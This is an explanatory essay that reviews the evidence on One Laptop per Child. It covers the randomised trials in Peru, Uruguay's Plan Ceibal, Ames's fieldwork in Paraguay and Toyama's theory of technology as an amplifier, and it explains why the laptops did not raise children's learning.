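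*Home Computers and Child Outcomes* (2013), an earlier working paper by Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, found that winners spent 19 more minutes a day on a computer at home than losers did. They seem to have spent much of the extra time on games and, to a lesser extent, music, and the laptops' records showed that use declined over the months. Winners were less likely to have gone to an internet café. They were also 6 percentage points less likely to have read a book, story or magazine the day before.

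Children who won an XO laptop by lottery scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of using the XO than those who didn't win one. But they were no better at using the internet or an ordinary Windows computer, and their teachers rated them as making less effort at school. The published version of the study reports no effect on academic achievement or on Raven's test of reasoning.

This trial is weaker evidence about OLPC than its title suggests. Half of the children who lost the lottery already had a computer at home, so for many winners the XO was a second one. Beuermann and colleagues also say that they did not set out to evaluate OLPC as a whole, which called for laptops throughout a community, connected to one another. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (2018) reports a related Peruvian experiment in which supplying the missing internet connection did not raise mathematics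 or reading scores. The Lima trial, in which the winners mainly taught themselves how to use an XO, does count against the simpler idea that a child who can take a laptop home will teach herself things that help at school.

### Ten years in 531 schools

Fifteen months may be too short to show the laptops' full effect. Teachers might need years to learn how to use them in class, and a child who grows up with one might benefit long after the first tests. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Public Economics*) reports the third trial, which tested for both kinds of delayed effect.

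*Laptops in the Long-Run*, a 2024 working paper by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, uses the original draw. The researchers began with 956 rural schools and left out 105 that had only one teacher, because the government had decided to give laptops to all of those. They also left out the 320 schools selected for the first trial, because its control schools were due to get laptops once it ended. That left 296 treated schools and 235 control schools. Treated schools had a laptop for every pupil by the end of 2009. The researchers used national examinations, school censuses and enrolment records to follow schools and pupils until 2019.

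Every year from 2009 to 2016, second-graders in these schools were due to sit a national examination in mathematics and reading. The treated schools did not pull ahead over time, which they should have done if teachers were gradually learning to use the laptops. In mathematics, for example, the estimated effect was −0.05 SD in 2009, 0.08 in 2015 and −0.09 in 2016, none clearly different from zero.

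The estimates for all eight years combined are slightly negative, at −0.04 SD in mathematics and −0.06 SD in reading. The working paper rules out gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading with 95 percent confidence. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, summarises the published article and gives the limit as 0.05 SD. The laptops therefore raised second-graders' scores by at most half as much as the median program in Evans and Yuan's review, which the first trial had not established. A modest loss remains possible, since the interval for mathematics extends down to about −0.14 SD.

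Second-graders had used the laptops for two years at most, so the researchers traced pupils to later examinations to see the effect of longer use. By eighth grade, pupils from treated schools scored 0.03 SD higher in mathematics and 0.01 SD lower in reading, and neither difference is statistically significant. These estimates are less reliable than those for second grade because the researchers could match only 48 percent of the pupils to an eighth-grade result. The published article also finds no significant effect on whether pupils completed primary or secondary school or enrolled in university.

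### Whether the laptops did harm

The one clearly unwelcome result is that slightly more pupils in the treated schools repeated a year. Between 2009 and 2016, about 87 percent of pupils in the control schools moved up a grade each year. The rate in the treated schools was 1.0 percentage point lower, or one more child in every hundred held back. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large if this were the only outcome tested, but the researchers also examined test scores, and testing more outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. In an April 2025 article for VoxDev, they note that after adjusting for this, the result is barely significant even at the looser 10 percent level.

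Versions of the study differ in how they report the harm. In 2024, the abstract of *Laptops in the Long-Run* on the development bank's website listed "negative and significant effects" on finishing school on time before its other findings. The working paper estimated that the program cut the share of pupils finishing on time by 2.2 percentage points in primary school and 3.1 points in secondary school. In February 2025, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, by Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, still listed lower on-time completion among the main results. The published abstract reports no significant effect on completion. The 2026 summary reports a 2.1-point fall in on-time primary completion but describes the estimate as too imprecise to rule out no effect.

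The estimates hardly changed between versions, so the difference is mainly in how much weight the researchers gave them. Someone who tests twenty outcomes at the 5 percent level should expect about one to look significant even if the program does nothing. The working paper already included a correction for this, after which the on-time results were no longer significant at the usual levels, and the researchers urged caution about them. The published wording is the better guide, since Peru's trials give some reason to suspect that laptops held a few children back but don't establish it.

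### What happened in the classrooms

In November 2013, four years after the laptops arrived, the researchers surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the 531 schools, half of them treatment schools and half controls. Their working paper gives these results.

| Outcome | Control schools | Difference in treated schools |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers with training in the XO | 28% | 35 points higher |
| Teachers' score on a test of XO skills | – | 0.16 SD higher, not significant |
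| Hours a week of computer use in class | 3.7 | 0.8 more, not significant |
| Pupils who take an XO home | 2% | 19 points higher |
| Pupils' score on a test of XO skills | – | 0.40 SD higher |
| Pupils' score on a test of internet skills | – | 0.08 SD higher, not significant |

Far more teachers in the treated schools than in the comparison schools had taken a course, but they were not measurably better at using the laptop and did not use computers much more in their lessons. The best estimate is that a school with a laptop for every child got about 48 minutes more computer use a week than a school with far fewer laptops, and only part of that time went on mathematics or reading. Such a small change in teaching seems unlikely to have produced a large change in test scores.

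The pupils learned to use the XO. The value of that skill depends on how well it carries over to the computers they would use later, and the evidence that it does is weak. Their advantage on a test of ordinary personal computers was less than half as large as with the XO and only marginally significant, and they had no clear advantage in using the internet. Ibarrarán writes that the Peruvian program's declared objective was achievement in mathematics and reading. This is a reason to judge the program by scores in those subjects, even though some of OLPC's defenders would say they are the wrong measure.

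### What a gain would have cost

A program with a small effect can still be worthwhile if it is cheap, so the limit of 0.05 SD must be weighed against the price. Governments paid about $200 for each XO. If each laptop serves one child, as OLPC intended, and the true effect on mathematics is the largest that the third trial allows, a gain of 0.1 SD costs $200 × (0.1 ÷ 0.05) = $400 per pupil. For reading, where the limit is 0.03 SD, the same calculation gives about $670.

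Peru spent about $438 on each primary pupil in 2008. At best, then, a gain in mathematics equal to the median in Evans and Yuan's review would have cost about as much as eleven months of a child's schooling. This figure is only for comparing the program with other uses of the money, because giving each child two laptops would not actually produce that gain.

The $400 figure leaves out training, repairs and electricity, and it assumes the most favourable effect that the data permit. The best estimate of the effect is slightly below zero, in which case no amount of spending on laptops would produce a gain. But the figure also assumes only one owner per laptop. If schools passed each machine on to a second, younger child, the cost would halve to $200. Schools had limited time to do this, however, because by 2014 the number of laptops per pupil in the treated schools had begun to fall as machines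 broke or went missing.

### How far the results reach

In the third trial, the government began sending some laptops to the control schools in 2011, and by 2019 these schools had about 0.4 per pupil. Comparing the two groups therefore understates any effect of having laptops rather than none. The understatement is small, because treated schools still had on average almost 0.9 more XOs per pupil than control schools between 2009 and 2016. If the effect is proportional to the number of laptops, correcting for this raises the limit in mathematics only from 0.05 to about 0.06 SD. Cueto and colleagues also report that their findings hold for the early years, when the control schools had almost no laptops.

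The trial is a better test of Papert's claim about sharing because the control schools later received some laptops too. In 2013 they had one XO for every four pupils, roughly like his classrooms with too few pencils. The treated schools had one for every child and did no better.

Missing examination results are another weakness. Each year between 2007 and 2013, 59 to 71 percent of the 531 schools held the second-grade examination, but only 39 percent did in 2016. This would bias the comparison if, for example, struggling schools dropped out more often in one group than in the other. The researchers found no sign of that, and leaving out the years with low coverage did not change the results.

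It is harder to say how well Peru's program represents OLPC's idea. EduTechDebate's *Let Us Discuss Results from a Randomized Control Trial of OLPC* (2012) called it one of the deployments most faithful to OLPC's principles, because it relied on exposure to the laptops and played down teacher training. Peru gave every child in the treated schools a laptop with open-source software, at the ages OLPC wanted. But hardly any of the schools had internet access in the early years, and many children could not take their laptops home. Some head teachers kept the laptops at school to protect them. Some parents also preferred this because they believed they would have to pay for a broken laptop, a fear Negroponte had also met in Cambodia.

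Cristia and colleagues estimated what the effect would have been if every child had taken the laptop home. They assumed that the whole effect came from home use and scaled up their result, which gave 0.01 SD with a standard error of 0.14. They thought a substantial benefit was unlikely, but the calculation can't exclude a gain of more than a quarter of an SD, which is within the confidence interval. The results also come mostly from small, poor, rural schools, so they are weak evidence about a national program like Uruguay's, which needs to be evaluated separately.

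The trials in Peru support the first step in the critics' argument, that the laptops did not improve learning as OLPC had promised. They support the second step, the critics' explanation of why, much less directly. Cueto and colleagues suggest that teachers needed more support in teaching with the laptops, which fits with how little the lessons changed. But the researchers did not give any group of schools both laptops and better support, so they could not observe whether that support would have helped. In the first trial, they compared pupils whose teachers had attended the ministry's 40-hour course with pupils in the control schools, and found no sign that the course had improved results. However, teachers were not assigned to the course at random, and the 2013 survey suggests that they learned little from it. The comparison is therefore evidence against that week of training, but does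 not show whether better training would have helped.

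## Failure by ignoring local conditions

The laptops did not raise test scores in Peru, possibly because the XO was suited to conditions different from those in the schools. A project fails by ignoring local conditions when its product needs surroundings or users that the place does not have and its sponsors could have found this out beforehand.

A different failure occurs when the product suits its users but no organisation has the duty, money and staff to keep it working. The test is whether a competent repair and training service would solve the problem. If it would not, the product is wrong for the place. For example, a repair service cannot connect a projector to a laptop that has no port for one. Electricity is a borderline case. A school with one power outlet cannot charge forty laptops, but an organisation with money can install more outlets, as the charity Paraguay Educa did in the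 schools where it ran OLPC's program.

### Scoring the gap in rural Peru

Richard Heeks, who studies information systems in developing countries, calls the difference between what a project's design assumes and the actual local conditions a "design-reality gap". *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* argues that overly large gaps are the underlying reason most government computer projects in developing countries fail wholly or partly.

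His model has seven dimensions: information, technology, work processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems and structures, and other resources such as money and time. An assessor scores each from 0 (the design requires no change from current practice) to 10, for a maximum total of 70.

*Tele-Education in South Africa* (Mars, 2014) applies the method to a service that taught doctors in distant hospitals by video link from the University of KwaZulu-Natal. Information scored 1 because the lectures hardly had to change. Technology scored 7 because the equipment was in place but the staff had no training in it. The total was 28, on the border between possible partial failure and possible complete failure, whereas a total of 14 or less suggests success.

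The same method works for OLPC in rural Peru. The facts in the table come mainly from Derndorfer's *OLPC in Peru*, a first-hand account of the program, and from Warschauer and Ames. Each score is a range because it is an illustrative judgement rather than a published figure.

| Dimension | What the plan needed | What rural schools had | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Teaching material on the laptop or online | 1.4% of schools online; teachers unaware of the ministry's guides | 5–7 |
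| Technology | Power to charge a laptop for every child | Almost 5% of schools without electricity; some others with one outlet | 5–8 |
| Processes | Children making things on their own laptops, at school and at home | Pupils copying text from the blackboard; 43% not taking laptops home | 6–8 |
| Objectives and values | Support for children directing their own learning | General goodwill, but a ministry that wanted better mathematics and reading | 4–7 |
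| Staffing and skills | People able to use, teach with and repair the XO | Many teachers new to computers; 10.5% receiving technical support | 7–9 |
| Management | An office able to track and support the laptops | A small unit with several other projects and no record of which child had which laptop | 5–7 |
| Other resources | Spare parts and the time to fit them | New stock from Lima often taking over three months | 4–7 |
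| **Total** | | | **36–53** |

Even the lowest total is well above 28. But the result depends on whose plan the assessor scores. Negroponte sometimes spoke as if children needed no help from adults, and on that view their teachers' lack of skill isn't a gap. Setting that row to zero still leaves a total of 29 to 44. The last three rows also overlap with the problem of missing institutions. The first four are closer to the question of fit, and on those alone Peru scores 20 to 30 out of 40, compared with 11 for the South African service.

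People who already know that a project disappointed tend to score it harshly, and the total score is a poor forecast anyway. The South African service scored 28 but lasted, and by 2014 it offered more than 1,400 hours of teaching a year. Mars thinks it grew because it met a real need. It scored only 1 on objectives and values because the hospitals and the university wanted the same thing. Adding up the seven scores hides this agreement, because a shortage of trained staff counts as much as a disagreement about the project's purpose.

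Part of the gap came from Peru's choice of schools. Oscar Becerra, who ran the program at the education ministry, recalls the reasoning in The Christian Science Monitor's *Logistics unhinge Peru's laptop dreams* (2013): "Let's begin with the poorest and the most remote." Derndorfer considers these the most challenging schools imaginable. The difficulty of these schools partly excuses the disappointing result, but it is a weak defense of the XO, because OLPC had designed it for children in places like these.

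The ministry knew how weak its teachers were. In *Oscar Becerra on OLPC Peru's Long-Term Impact*, Becerra says he developed the program in light of a January 2007 national assessment of 180,000 teachers, in which 62 percent fell short of a standard in reading comprehension. The ministry knew less about its school buildings. According to Derndorfer, official records listed a school as having electricity when its only outlet was in the principal's office. The ministry later bought 45,000 solar panels, though many of the schools were in regions with long rainy seasons.

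### A laptop built for dust and sunlight

The XO's engineers had thought hard about dirt, glare and scarce power, so the charge of ignoring local conditions seems unfair to them. Kraemer and colleagues credit them with close attention to the needs of pupils in poor rural areas, and say that OLPC went wrong on the social and institutional side. This is broadly right, but it understates the problems with the hardware. Several of the XO's worst faults came from the features that people admired.

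The clearest case is the screen, for which OLPC developed a new kind of display that was readable in sunlight, so no other laptop's screen would fit. Warschauer and Ames report that a replacement cost $65 in Paraguay, about a third of the price of a new XO and more than many parents could pay. The membrane that protected the keyboard from spills was so thin that it broke and keys fell off. In Uruguay, 33 percent of reported technical problems required a new keyboard and 25 percent required a new screen.

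To save power and keep the machine robust, OLPC used a slow processor and little memory, which made it difficult to run two programs at once or open several web pages. The battery still lasted only a couple of hours, not the full day that OLPC had advertised. At a school with one outlet, a child's laptop could easily run out of power before the end of the morning. Ames told Jenkins that the laptops were also too slow, and their batteries drained too fast, for the mesh network to work.

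OLPC also gave the XO a security system that could lock a stolen machine, because many people feared that thieves would sell the laptops on a black market. Ames found that theft was "basically nonexistent" in Paraguay, but breakage was a serious problem. In Uruguay the system locked 50,000 laptops by mistake, and technicians had to unlock them one by one. Peru could not have used the system to disable an individual child's stolen laptop, because its records showed only which batch had gone to which school.

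Some of the XO's faults were ordinary hardware defects, unrelated to conditions in poor countries. The touchpad lost sensitivity with age, so the pointer drifted away from its target, and the charger cable broke easily. Children in Boston would have had the same problems, although they could have replaced the cable sooner.

The XO was better suited to the weather than to the classroom. It had one gigabyte of storage, and when that was full, pupils had to delete their work or wipe the machine. It had no projector output and no software for handing out, collecting or marking work, so teachers had to walk around and look at each small screen to see what the class had done. The keyboard was too small for adult hands, and Sugar worked unlike any system a teacher might have used before. In Peru, according to Derndorfer, the commands for fixing common faults were in English.

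These omissions fit the definition best. The XO was designed for children exploring alone or together, but the schools had a teacher trying to get thirty pupils through a curriculum. Warschauer and Ames attribute some of the XO's problems to haste, some to ignorance of how people use laptops outside a laboratory, and some to deliberate decisions. They don't assign every fault to one of these causes, but one would expect people who thought children would be the ones to change education to produce a laptop with nothing in it for the teacher.

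Uruguay had an extensive repair service that was free or subsidised, yet a 2010 survey found 27.4 percent of its laptops out of use, and 33.7 percent in the poorest schools. Better institutions would have reduced the damage in other countries, but Uruguay's figures suggest that the XO's design would still have made it unreliable.

### What children in Paraguay did with the laptops

Finding out whether a laptop suits the children at a school takes much longer than counting the school's power outlets. Morgan Ames spent seven months on fieldwork in Paraguay, mostly in 2010, observing and interviewing people in Paraguay Educa's project, which had about 10,000 laptops. The project is a useful test because it had full-time teacher trainers and a repair team, so a lack of support does not easily explain what the children did.

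In *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide*, Ames (2021) reports that two-thirds of pupils with OLPC's XO laptops had no interest in using them outside school, and that most teachers soon gave up on them in class. The remaining third mainly wanted music, videos and games, although OLPC had designed the XO to make such uses harder. Some pupils had removed the program their teacher wanted to use in class.

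A few children became the makers Papert had hoped for. Connected Learning Alliance's *Children and Computers in Paraguay* (2013) describes children who called themselves "scratcheros", after the programming language Scratch, and became local experts whom others asked for help. When Ames visited their homes, she found that all of their parents cared a great deal about education. The parents often knew little about computers, but they could tell which activities were educational and steered their children towards them. Many of these children already had a computer at home, which was rare in Paraguay. The XO seems to have suited children who had an adult to guide them, rather than the unguided children OLPC had promised it to.

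In *The Charisma Machine*, Ames argues that OLPC designed the XO for the "technically precocious boy", a child much like the programmers as they remembered themselves. Her evidence includes dozens and perhaps hundreds of discussions in which contributors and supporters compared the XO to the Commodores, Amigas and Apple IIs they had used when young. She told Jenkins that some defended the XO's weak hardware by arguing that those computers had captivated them without fancy graphics or much memory, so the XO didn't need more. But children in 2010 knew about online video and had no fond memories of the Apple II. Ames acknowledges that saving power was still a driving reason for the weak hardware, so nostalgia better explains why OLPC's supporters accepted the compromise than why the engineers made it.

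Her figures come from fieldwork on one project in one provincial area, rather than a random survey. In Peru, where pupils used the laptops mostly during school hours, games and music dominated less, but programming was rare there too. Warschauer and Ames cite similar results from a pilot in Haiti, where many pupils avoided whatever confused them and kept to simple activities.

Ames also uses her fieldwork to dispute other critics who saw OLPC as cultural imperialism, an attempt by rich countries to impose their values on children elsewhere. She told Jenkins that nearly all of these critics had never seen the laptops in use and were "missing half the story". Almost none of the children she watched cared about OLPC's vision or its constructionist software. If they used the laptop at all, they used it for interests they already had. A theory in which the XO remakes children's minds overestimates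 the laptop's power over children, who decided for themselves whether and how to use it.

Ames does not excuse OLPC's leaders, who talked of children overtaking the adults around them, teaching themselves English and programming, and transforming their cultures. She objects that this treats children as if they did not quite belong to their own culture. It also leaves the children to take the blame if nothing changes. Their indifference shows that the attempt failed, but that does not justify it.

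The music and videos complicate the idea of a design-reality gap. *The Origins of Failure*, by Masiero, examines systems that seem to match their users' view of reality but still disappoint the people who commissioned them. *Design-intentionality gaps* argues that Heeks's model works for systems that the intended users don't use, but not for systems that fail to meet somebody's expectations. Paraguay had both kinds of failure. The XO did not suit the two-thirds who ignored it. It suited a child who filled it with songs well enough, but her purposes differed from OLPC's. A faster laptop with more storage would have met local demand better, but it might have taken children even further from what Papert had in mind.

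### Whether pilots would have caught the faults

Warschauer and Ames believe that more pilots would have exposed the XO's faults. The pilots that did take place had mixed results. By 2009, evaluations in about half a dozen countries had reported higher enrolment, better attendance and more class participation. Kraemer and colleagues doubt that the laptops caused these changes, because many of the evaluations were neither independent nor systematic. Independent evaluations in Ethiopia and Uruguay did find faulty keyboards or touchpads, unreliable software, and problems with connections and teacher training. Pilots could therefore expose such faults if they were evaluated independently.

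A pilot also had to last long enough to show whether people kept using the laptops. In Peru, 69 percent of teachers who had received their XOs less than two months earlier said they used them at least three times a week, compared with 40 percent of those who had had them longer. A pilot of a few weeks would have missed this decline. Birmingham, Alabama, tried the XO in a single school for less than six weeks before giving one to every child in the first five grades. Within twenty months, many of the laptops were unusable, and pupils hardly used them in school.

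The hardware's weaknesses took longer still to appear. OLPC's leaders had told Paraguay Educa that the XO was rugged enough to be thrown around, and Negroponte liked to toss one across the stage during his talks. OLPC sent 1 percent extra as spares. Just over a year after Paraguay Educa handed out the laptops, 15 percent did not work, and at least another 15 percent had missing keys, dead pixels or other damage. When Ames returned in 2013, one participant's generous estimate was that 40 percent still worked.

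Peru began with a pilot of 60 laptops in the village of Arahuay in May 2007 and placed its national order about six months later, around the time mass production started. The ministry thus committed itself before anyone had used the mass-produced XO for a school year. A full year's trial of that model would have delayed the program less than Negroponte's talk of urgency suggests, because it would have ended in late 2008, when only about 40,000 of Peru's laptops were in use.

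Some of the mismatches could have been found without a pilot. A teacher shown the specifications could have asked where to plug in the projector. A survey of the schools could have shown how many outlets they had across thousands of villages, which a trial in one village could not. The social mismatch would have been the hardest to catch, because someone would have had to spend months watching what children did outside lessons and then persuade the sponsors that it mattered.

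OLPC corrected the keyboard and touchpad in its next model, the XO-1.5. By then about 1.5 million laptops were in use, almost all of them the first model. The improved keyboard could in theory replace the old one, but the new touchpad was a different size and did not fit.

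## Failure by missing institutions

Even a laptop that suits a school will fall out of use if no organisation has the duty, money and staff to replace its keyboard, show the teacher how to use it in a lesson and pay for the internet connection. A charity funded by a two-year donation may have the staff but run out of money when the donation ends. A school district with enough money and staff may still consider the laptops the mayor's responsibility.

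OLPC planned to leave most of this work to others. According to Kraemer and colleagues, it expected the governments that bought XOs to maintain them, train the teachers and even sponsor software in local languages. OLPC worked with voluntary organisations in some countries, and in 2007 Brightstar, a mobile-phone distributor in Miami, agreed to help with delivery worldwide. None of these partners could have supported millions of laptops. In Peru, if a child's XO failed, the family had to replace it or the child went without.

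Papert expected the children to do most of the maintenance. Warschauer and Ames quote him as claiming that an eight-year-old could do 90 percent of technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it. They accept that this may be true in theory. But even if a child can fit a new screen, someone still has to pay for the screen.

### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who had worked on educational technology in India, developed a general theory of why such support matters. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies what people and organisations are already able and willing to do, rather than adding a fixed benefit wherever someone installs it.

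Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village who each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more, because she has more education, richer contacts and more practice at organising people. The computers are identical, so they can't explain the difference. He adds that people also want different things from a computer, and that most, rich or poor, prefer entertainment to self-improvement after a long day's work. A free laptop removes the difference in access between rich and poor children but leaves the differences in skill and motivation.

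Toyama does not use algebra, but it makes the contrast clearer. Let C be a school's capacity to teach and b a positive number. If laptops add to learning, every school that gets them gains b. If they amplify the school's capacity, it gains b × C, so a school with twice the capacity gains twice as much and a school with none gains nothing. Laptops would then be a poor way to make up for bad schools, because they would do least where children most need help.

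Toyama (2015) calls this the "Law of Amplification" in *Why Technology Alone Won't Fix Schools*, an extract from his book *Geek Heresy*. He uses it to predict that computers will help some strong schools, the ones pilot studies tend to highlight, and distract weak schools from their main task. He expects the gains and losses to roughly cancel out across a representative set of schools.

Toyama's claim that laptops multiply existing capacity doesn't by itself explain why weak schools would do worse with them, because multiplying a small capacity still gives a small gain. To explain the losses, he needs a second claim, that laptops also amplify children's appetite for distraction, which usually prevails when no adult is guiding them. This is plausible, and it fits well with the children in Lima and Paraguay who filled their XOs with games and music. But because the two effects oppose each other,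 the theory is consistent with a gain, a loss or no change unless someone has measured both before the laptops arrive.

An average effect of zero is also weak evidence for amplification, because researchers would find the same result if laptops had no effect on anyone. Toyama cites a randomised trial in California by the economists Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson, in which pupils who received laptops did no better in grades, test scores or attendance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show that the stronger pupils gained and the weaker ones lost.

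Toyama advises using technology to support organisations that already do their job well. Peru did the reverse when it sent its first laptops to its poorest and most remote schools.

### Three programs with the same laptop

The government of Uruguay, the charity Paraguay Educa and the city of Birmingham, Alabama all gave children XO laptops, but they provided very different amounts of support with them.

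Birmingham's mayor, Larry Langford, shared Negroponte's view and announced that children with XOs would teach the adults about the world if the adults got "out of their way". He and the city council pressed the program on a school district that had shown little interest in it. The city offered teachers two hours of paid training, and few attended further unpaid sessions. It budgeted nothing to connect elementary classrooms to the internet and gave the schools no help with repairs. Within six months, 16 percent of the children surveyed had a laptop problem that nobody had fixed. The children also reported using computers less for research and homework than before they got an XO, and much more for online chat. The council later cut off the program's funding.

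Birmingham's trouble was that the people who ran its schools had not bought the laptops and had never taken on the job of making them useful. The United States has plenty of technicians and teacher trainers, so the cause was not a general shortage of skills.

Paraguay Educa started with 4,000 laptops in ten schools. In December 2009 it redesigned its training and hired fifteen local trainers to work full-time in the schools. They helped teachers plan and give lessons, and taught some pupils programming. A separate technical team visited each school once a week. The charity also tested and improved the Sugar software with its users. Warschauer and Ames report that teachers used the laptops significantly more in class after this expansion.

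Paraguay Educa had roughly one trainer for every 270 laptops. At the same ratio, Uruguay would have needed about 1,500 trainers in 2010. Warschauer and Ames thought that Paraguay Educa could not expand its model without a much larger partner. Even its existing schools depended on an internet connection that a phone company had donated for two years. It is also hard to tell how much the laptops themselves contributed, because fifteen extra adults working in ten schools might have helped the pupils without them.

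Uruguay had the money and organisation that Paraguay Educa lacked. Its income per head was about $12,600, and almost 98 percent of adults could read. Under Plan Ceibal, a family could post a broken laptop for free, take it to one of forty local repair centres, or wait for a mobile team to come to the school. The government was also installing relay points to bring a wireless signal within 300 metres of children's homes.

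The table compares the three programs, mainly from Warschauer and Ames's account. The breakage figure for Paraguay comes from Ames's fieldwork.

| | Birmingham | Paraguay Educa | Plan Ceibal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation in charge | City government, with a reluctant school district | Charity | State agency |
| Teacher training | Two paid hours | Fifteen full-time trainers in the schools | Optional courses and online or televised material |
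| Repair | No support | Weekly technical visits; parents usually paid for parts | Free or subsidised nationwide |
| Internet at school | Missing from most classrooms | Donated for two years | Available to 98% of children with XOs |
| Use in class | 80.3% of pupils said seldom or never | Rose after the trainers arrived | 21.5% of teachers used XOs daily or almost daily for individual work |
| Laptops out of use | About 60% of pupils at one school had no working XO with them after 19 months | 15% after just over a year | 27.4% in 2010 |

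The figures in the last row are not strictly comparable. The Birmingham figure comes from a visit to a single school, where 40.3 percent of pupils had a working XO with them, while the Uruguayan figure comes from a national survey. The laptops also differed in age. Even so, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if a repair service keeps more laptops running.

Uruguay's service could not keep up with the XO's defects, however. Plan Ceibal gave schools enough spare laptops for 3 percent of their pupils, when 27 percent of the machines were out of use. The spares would have covered about one broken laptop in nine. A teacher who plans a lesson around laptops needs nearly every pupil to have a working one, so the broken machines also spoil the lesson for pupils whose laptops work.

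Even when the laptops worked, teachers did not always use them. A quarter of Uruguay's teachers used the XO for individual work less than once a week. Warschauer and Ames say that pupils in more conventional American laptop programs typically used laptops for about two hours every school day.

In Uruguay, this support cost slightly more than the laptops. Americas Quarterly's *The Digital Divide and Social Inclusion* calculates that an XO lasting four years cost about $47 a year, but that Uruguay's total was about $100 per child per year, including internet access, spares, delivery, running costs and teacher training. Haiti's entire education budget in 2006 was about $41 per child, so a country that poor could not have copied Uruguay even if OLPC had given it the laptops.

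### What Uruguay's pupils gained

Two studies, one of test scores and one of how long pupils stayed in education, found no sign that laptops did better in Uruguay than in Peru. They should have done better there if laptops fail for lack of repair, internet access and a permanent organisation, because Uruguay had all three.

de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014), in *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, used the order in which the laptops arrived. They followed about 2,600 pupils in state schools who took mathematics and reading tests in October 2006, mostly before their fourth year of school, and again in October 2009. By the second test every pupil had a laptop, but some had owned one for almost two years and others for less than a month. If laptops improve learning, the children who had owned them longest should have made the most progress.

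Pupils who had owned laptops longer at first seemed to do better in mathematics, by 0.16 SD for each year of ownership. But Montevideo, the capital, had received its laptops last, so pupils who had owned them longer tended to live elsewhere, where schools were improving at a different rate. When de Melo and colleagues left Montevideo out, the gain was no longer statistically significant, and after allowing for the different trends they concluded that the laptops had no effect on mathematics or reading. They suggest one reason is that pupils mainly used the laptops in class to look things up on the internet. School principals surveyed that same October were extremely positive about Ceibal's effect on learning.

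This is weaker evidence than Peru's lotteries provide, because the government chose which provinces went first and two years is a short time. *What works to improve early grade literacy in Latin America*, a review of many studies, pooled the Uruguayan result with two of the Peruvian trials and found an effect on reading of −0.06 SD (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.00). It warns that selection bias may affect the Uruguayan part.

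Yanguas (2020), in *Technology and Educational Choices*, looked for later benefits. Plan Ceibal reached middle schools soon after primary schools, so pupils already in high school missed it, while slightly younger ones got laptops. Yanguas estimated the trend in education levels in each of Uruguay's nineteen provinces before the program, projected it forward, and checked whether pupils with laptops did better than the projection by about age 19.

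About 35 percent of the pupils had finished high school, 3 percentage points below the projection (with a confidence interval from 10 points below to 2.5 above). Entry to tertiary education was 4 points below (from 9 below to 1 above). These intervals rule out the large improvement Negroponte had promised, but not a small one. The gap in schooling between state and private pupils also remained after state pupils had caught up in access to computers.

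Two features of Yanguas's study limit what we can learn from it about growing up with a laptop. The youngest people in it had started school by 2005, more than two years before the first province received its laptops, so nobody in the study had an XO when they started school. The older pupils who had missed the program also gradually acquired computers. By 18 they were as likely to have one at home as the pupils Ceibal had served, so Yanguas was comparing people who got a computer earlier with people who got one later.

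Uruguay's laptops had a permanent agency behind them, yet pupils did not measurably learn more or stay longer in education. That is a serious problem for the view that OLPC needed only better support. But de Melo and colleagues' description of Ceibal suggests where the support was thin. The agency reported directly to the president and stood outside ANEP, the authority that runs Uruguay's state schools, which sped up the rollout but made coordination with teachers harder. Courses were compulsory only for school inspectors and for teachers who applied to advise schools on the laptops. The internet connections were also weaker than the national figures indicate. In 2009, 83 percent of principals said that fewer than half of their pupils could be online at the same time.

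Ceibal was responsible for maintaining the laptops and had the money and staff to do so, but ANEP was responsible for teaching. Uruguay's results are therefore good evidence against the idea that laptops improve learning as long as they are repaired and connected. They show little about whether laptops help when teachers know how to use them, because ANEP began assigning technology support teachers to schools only in 2012, after the 2009 tests.

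Ceibal also added teaching programs that the first pupils never had, including a mathematics platform that adapts to each pupil. Yanguas thinks some of these additions are promising and cites a 2017 evaluation of the platform by Marcelo Perera and Diego Aboal. A good result for the platform would support using software made for teaching mathematics, but not the original claim that a general-purpose laptop is enough.

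### What would count against the theory

Every school system lacks something, so critics who look for missing support after a program fails will find it, and they would have found it in a successful program too. Someone who believes in amplification can therefore always explain the Uruguayan results by pointing out that training was optional. Warschauer and Ames wrote in 2010 that Uruguay's support was extensive, "though perhaps insufficient", a description that would have fit either success or failure.

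*Why online science education falls short* offers this kind of explanation for Brazil, citing a national review which found that laptops failed to improve learning without teacher training and planning. The review may well be right, but the failure of a program without training does not show that training would have saved it. A reply to Toyama in Boston Review notes that most technology projects fail even in Silicon Valley, where skill and motivation are abundant. Some of the failures in poor countries would presumably have happened with excellent institutions too.

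The theory is testable only if it specifies in advance which schools have enough capacity and predicts that laptops will help those schools more than others. It would then be wrong if weak schools or poor pupils gained most. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* reports a result like that from a free laptop program in India. Basic math skills improved among students who were likely to have been in the program, and improved most in poor households, so poorer students partly caught up with richer ones. They spent more time studying at school and on their own, and less with private tutors.

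Toyama predicts wider gaps, so this result counts against his theory. It is not decisive, because the researchers compared groups with different chances of getting a laptop instead of assigning laptops at random. Poor students may also have had capable teachers and lacked only a computer, in which case the laptops would have amplified good teaching, as the theory predicts. But anyone who defends the theory this way should be able to show that those teachers were better.

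Two other results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others on Peruvian schools that received internet access. Second-graders' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. XOs made no difference on the same national examination, but these gains show that Peru's schools could benefit from some technology. The gains grew slowly, which suggests that schools had to learn how to use the connection and fits the view that technology needs complements. Cueto and colleagues also cite a second study by Yanguas, which found that wider access to computers and the internet in Argentina was associated with higher rates of promotion and graduation in secondary school. Nobody has shown that Argentina's schools were enough stronger than Uruguay's for amplification to explain the difference in results.

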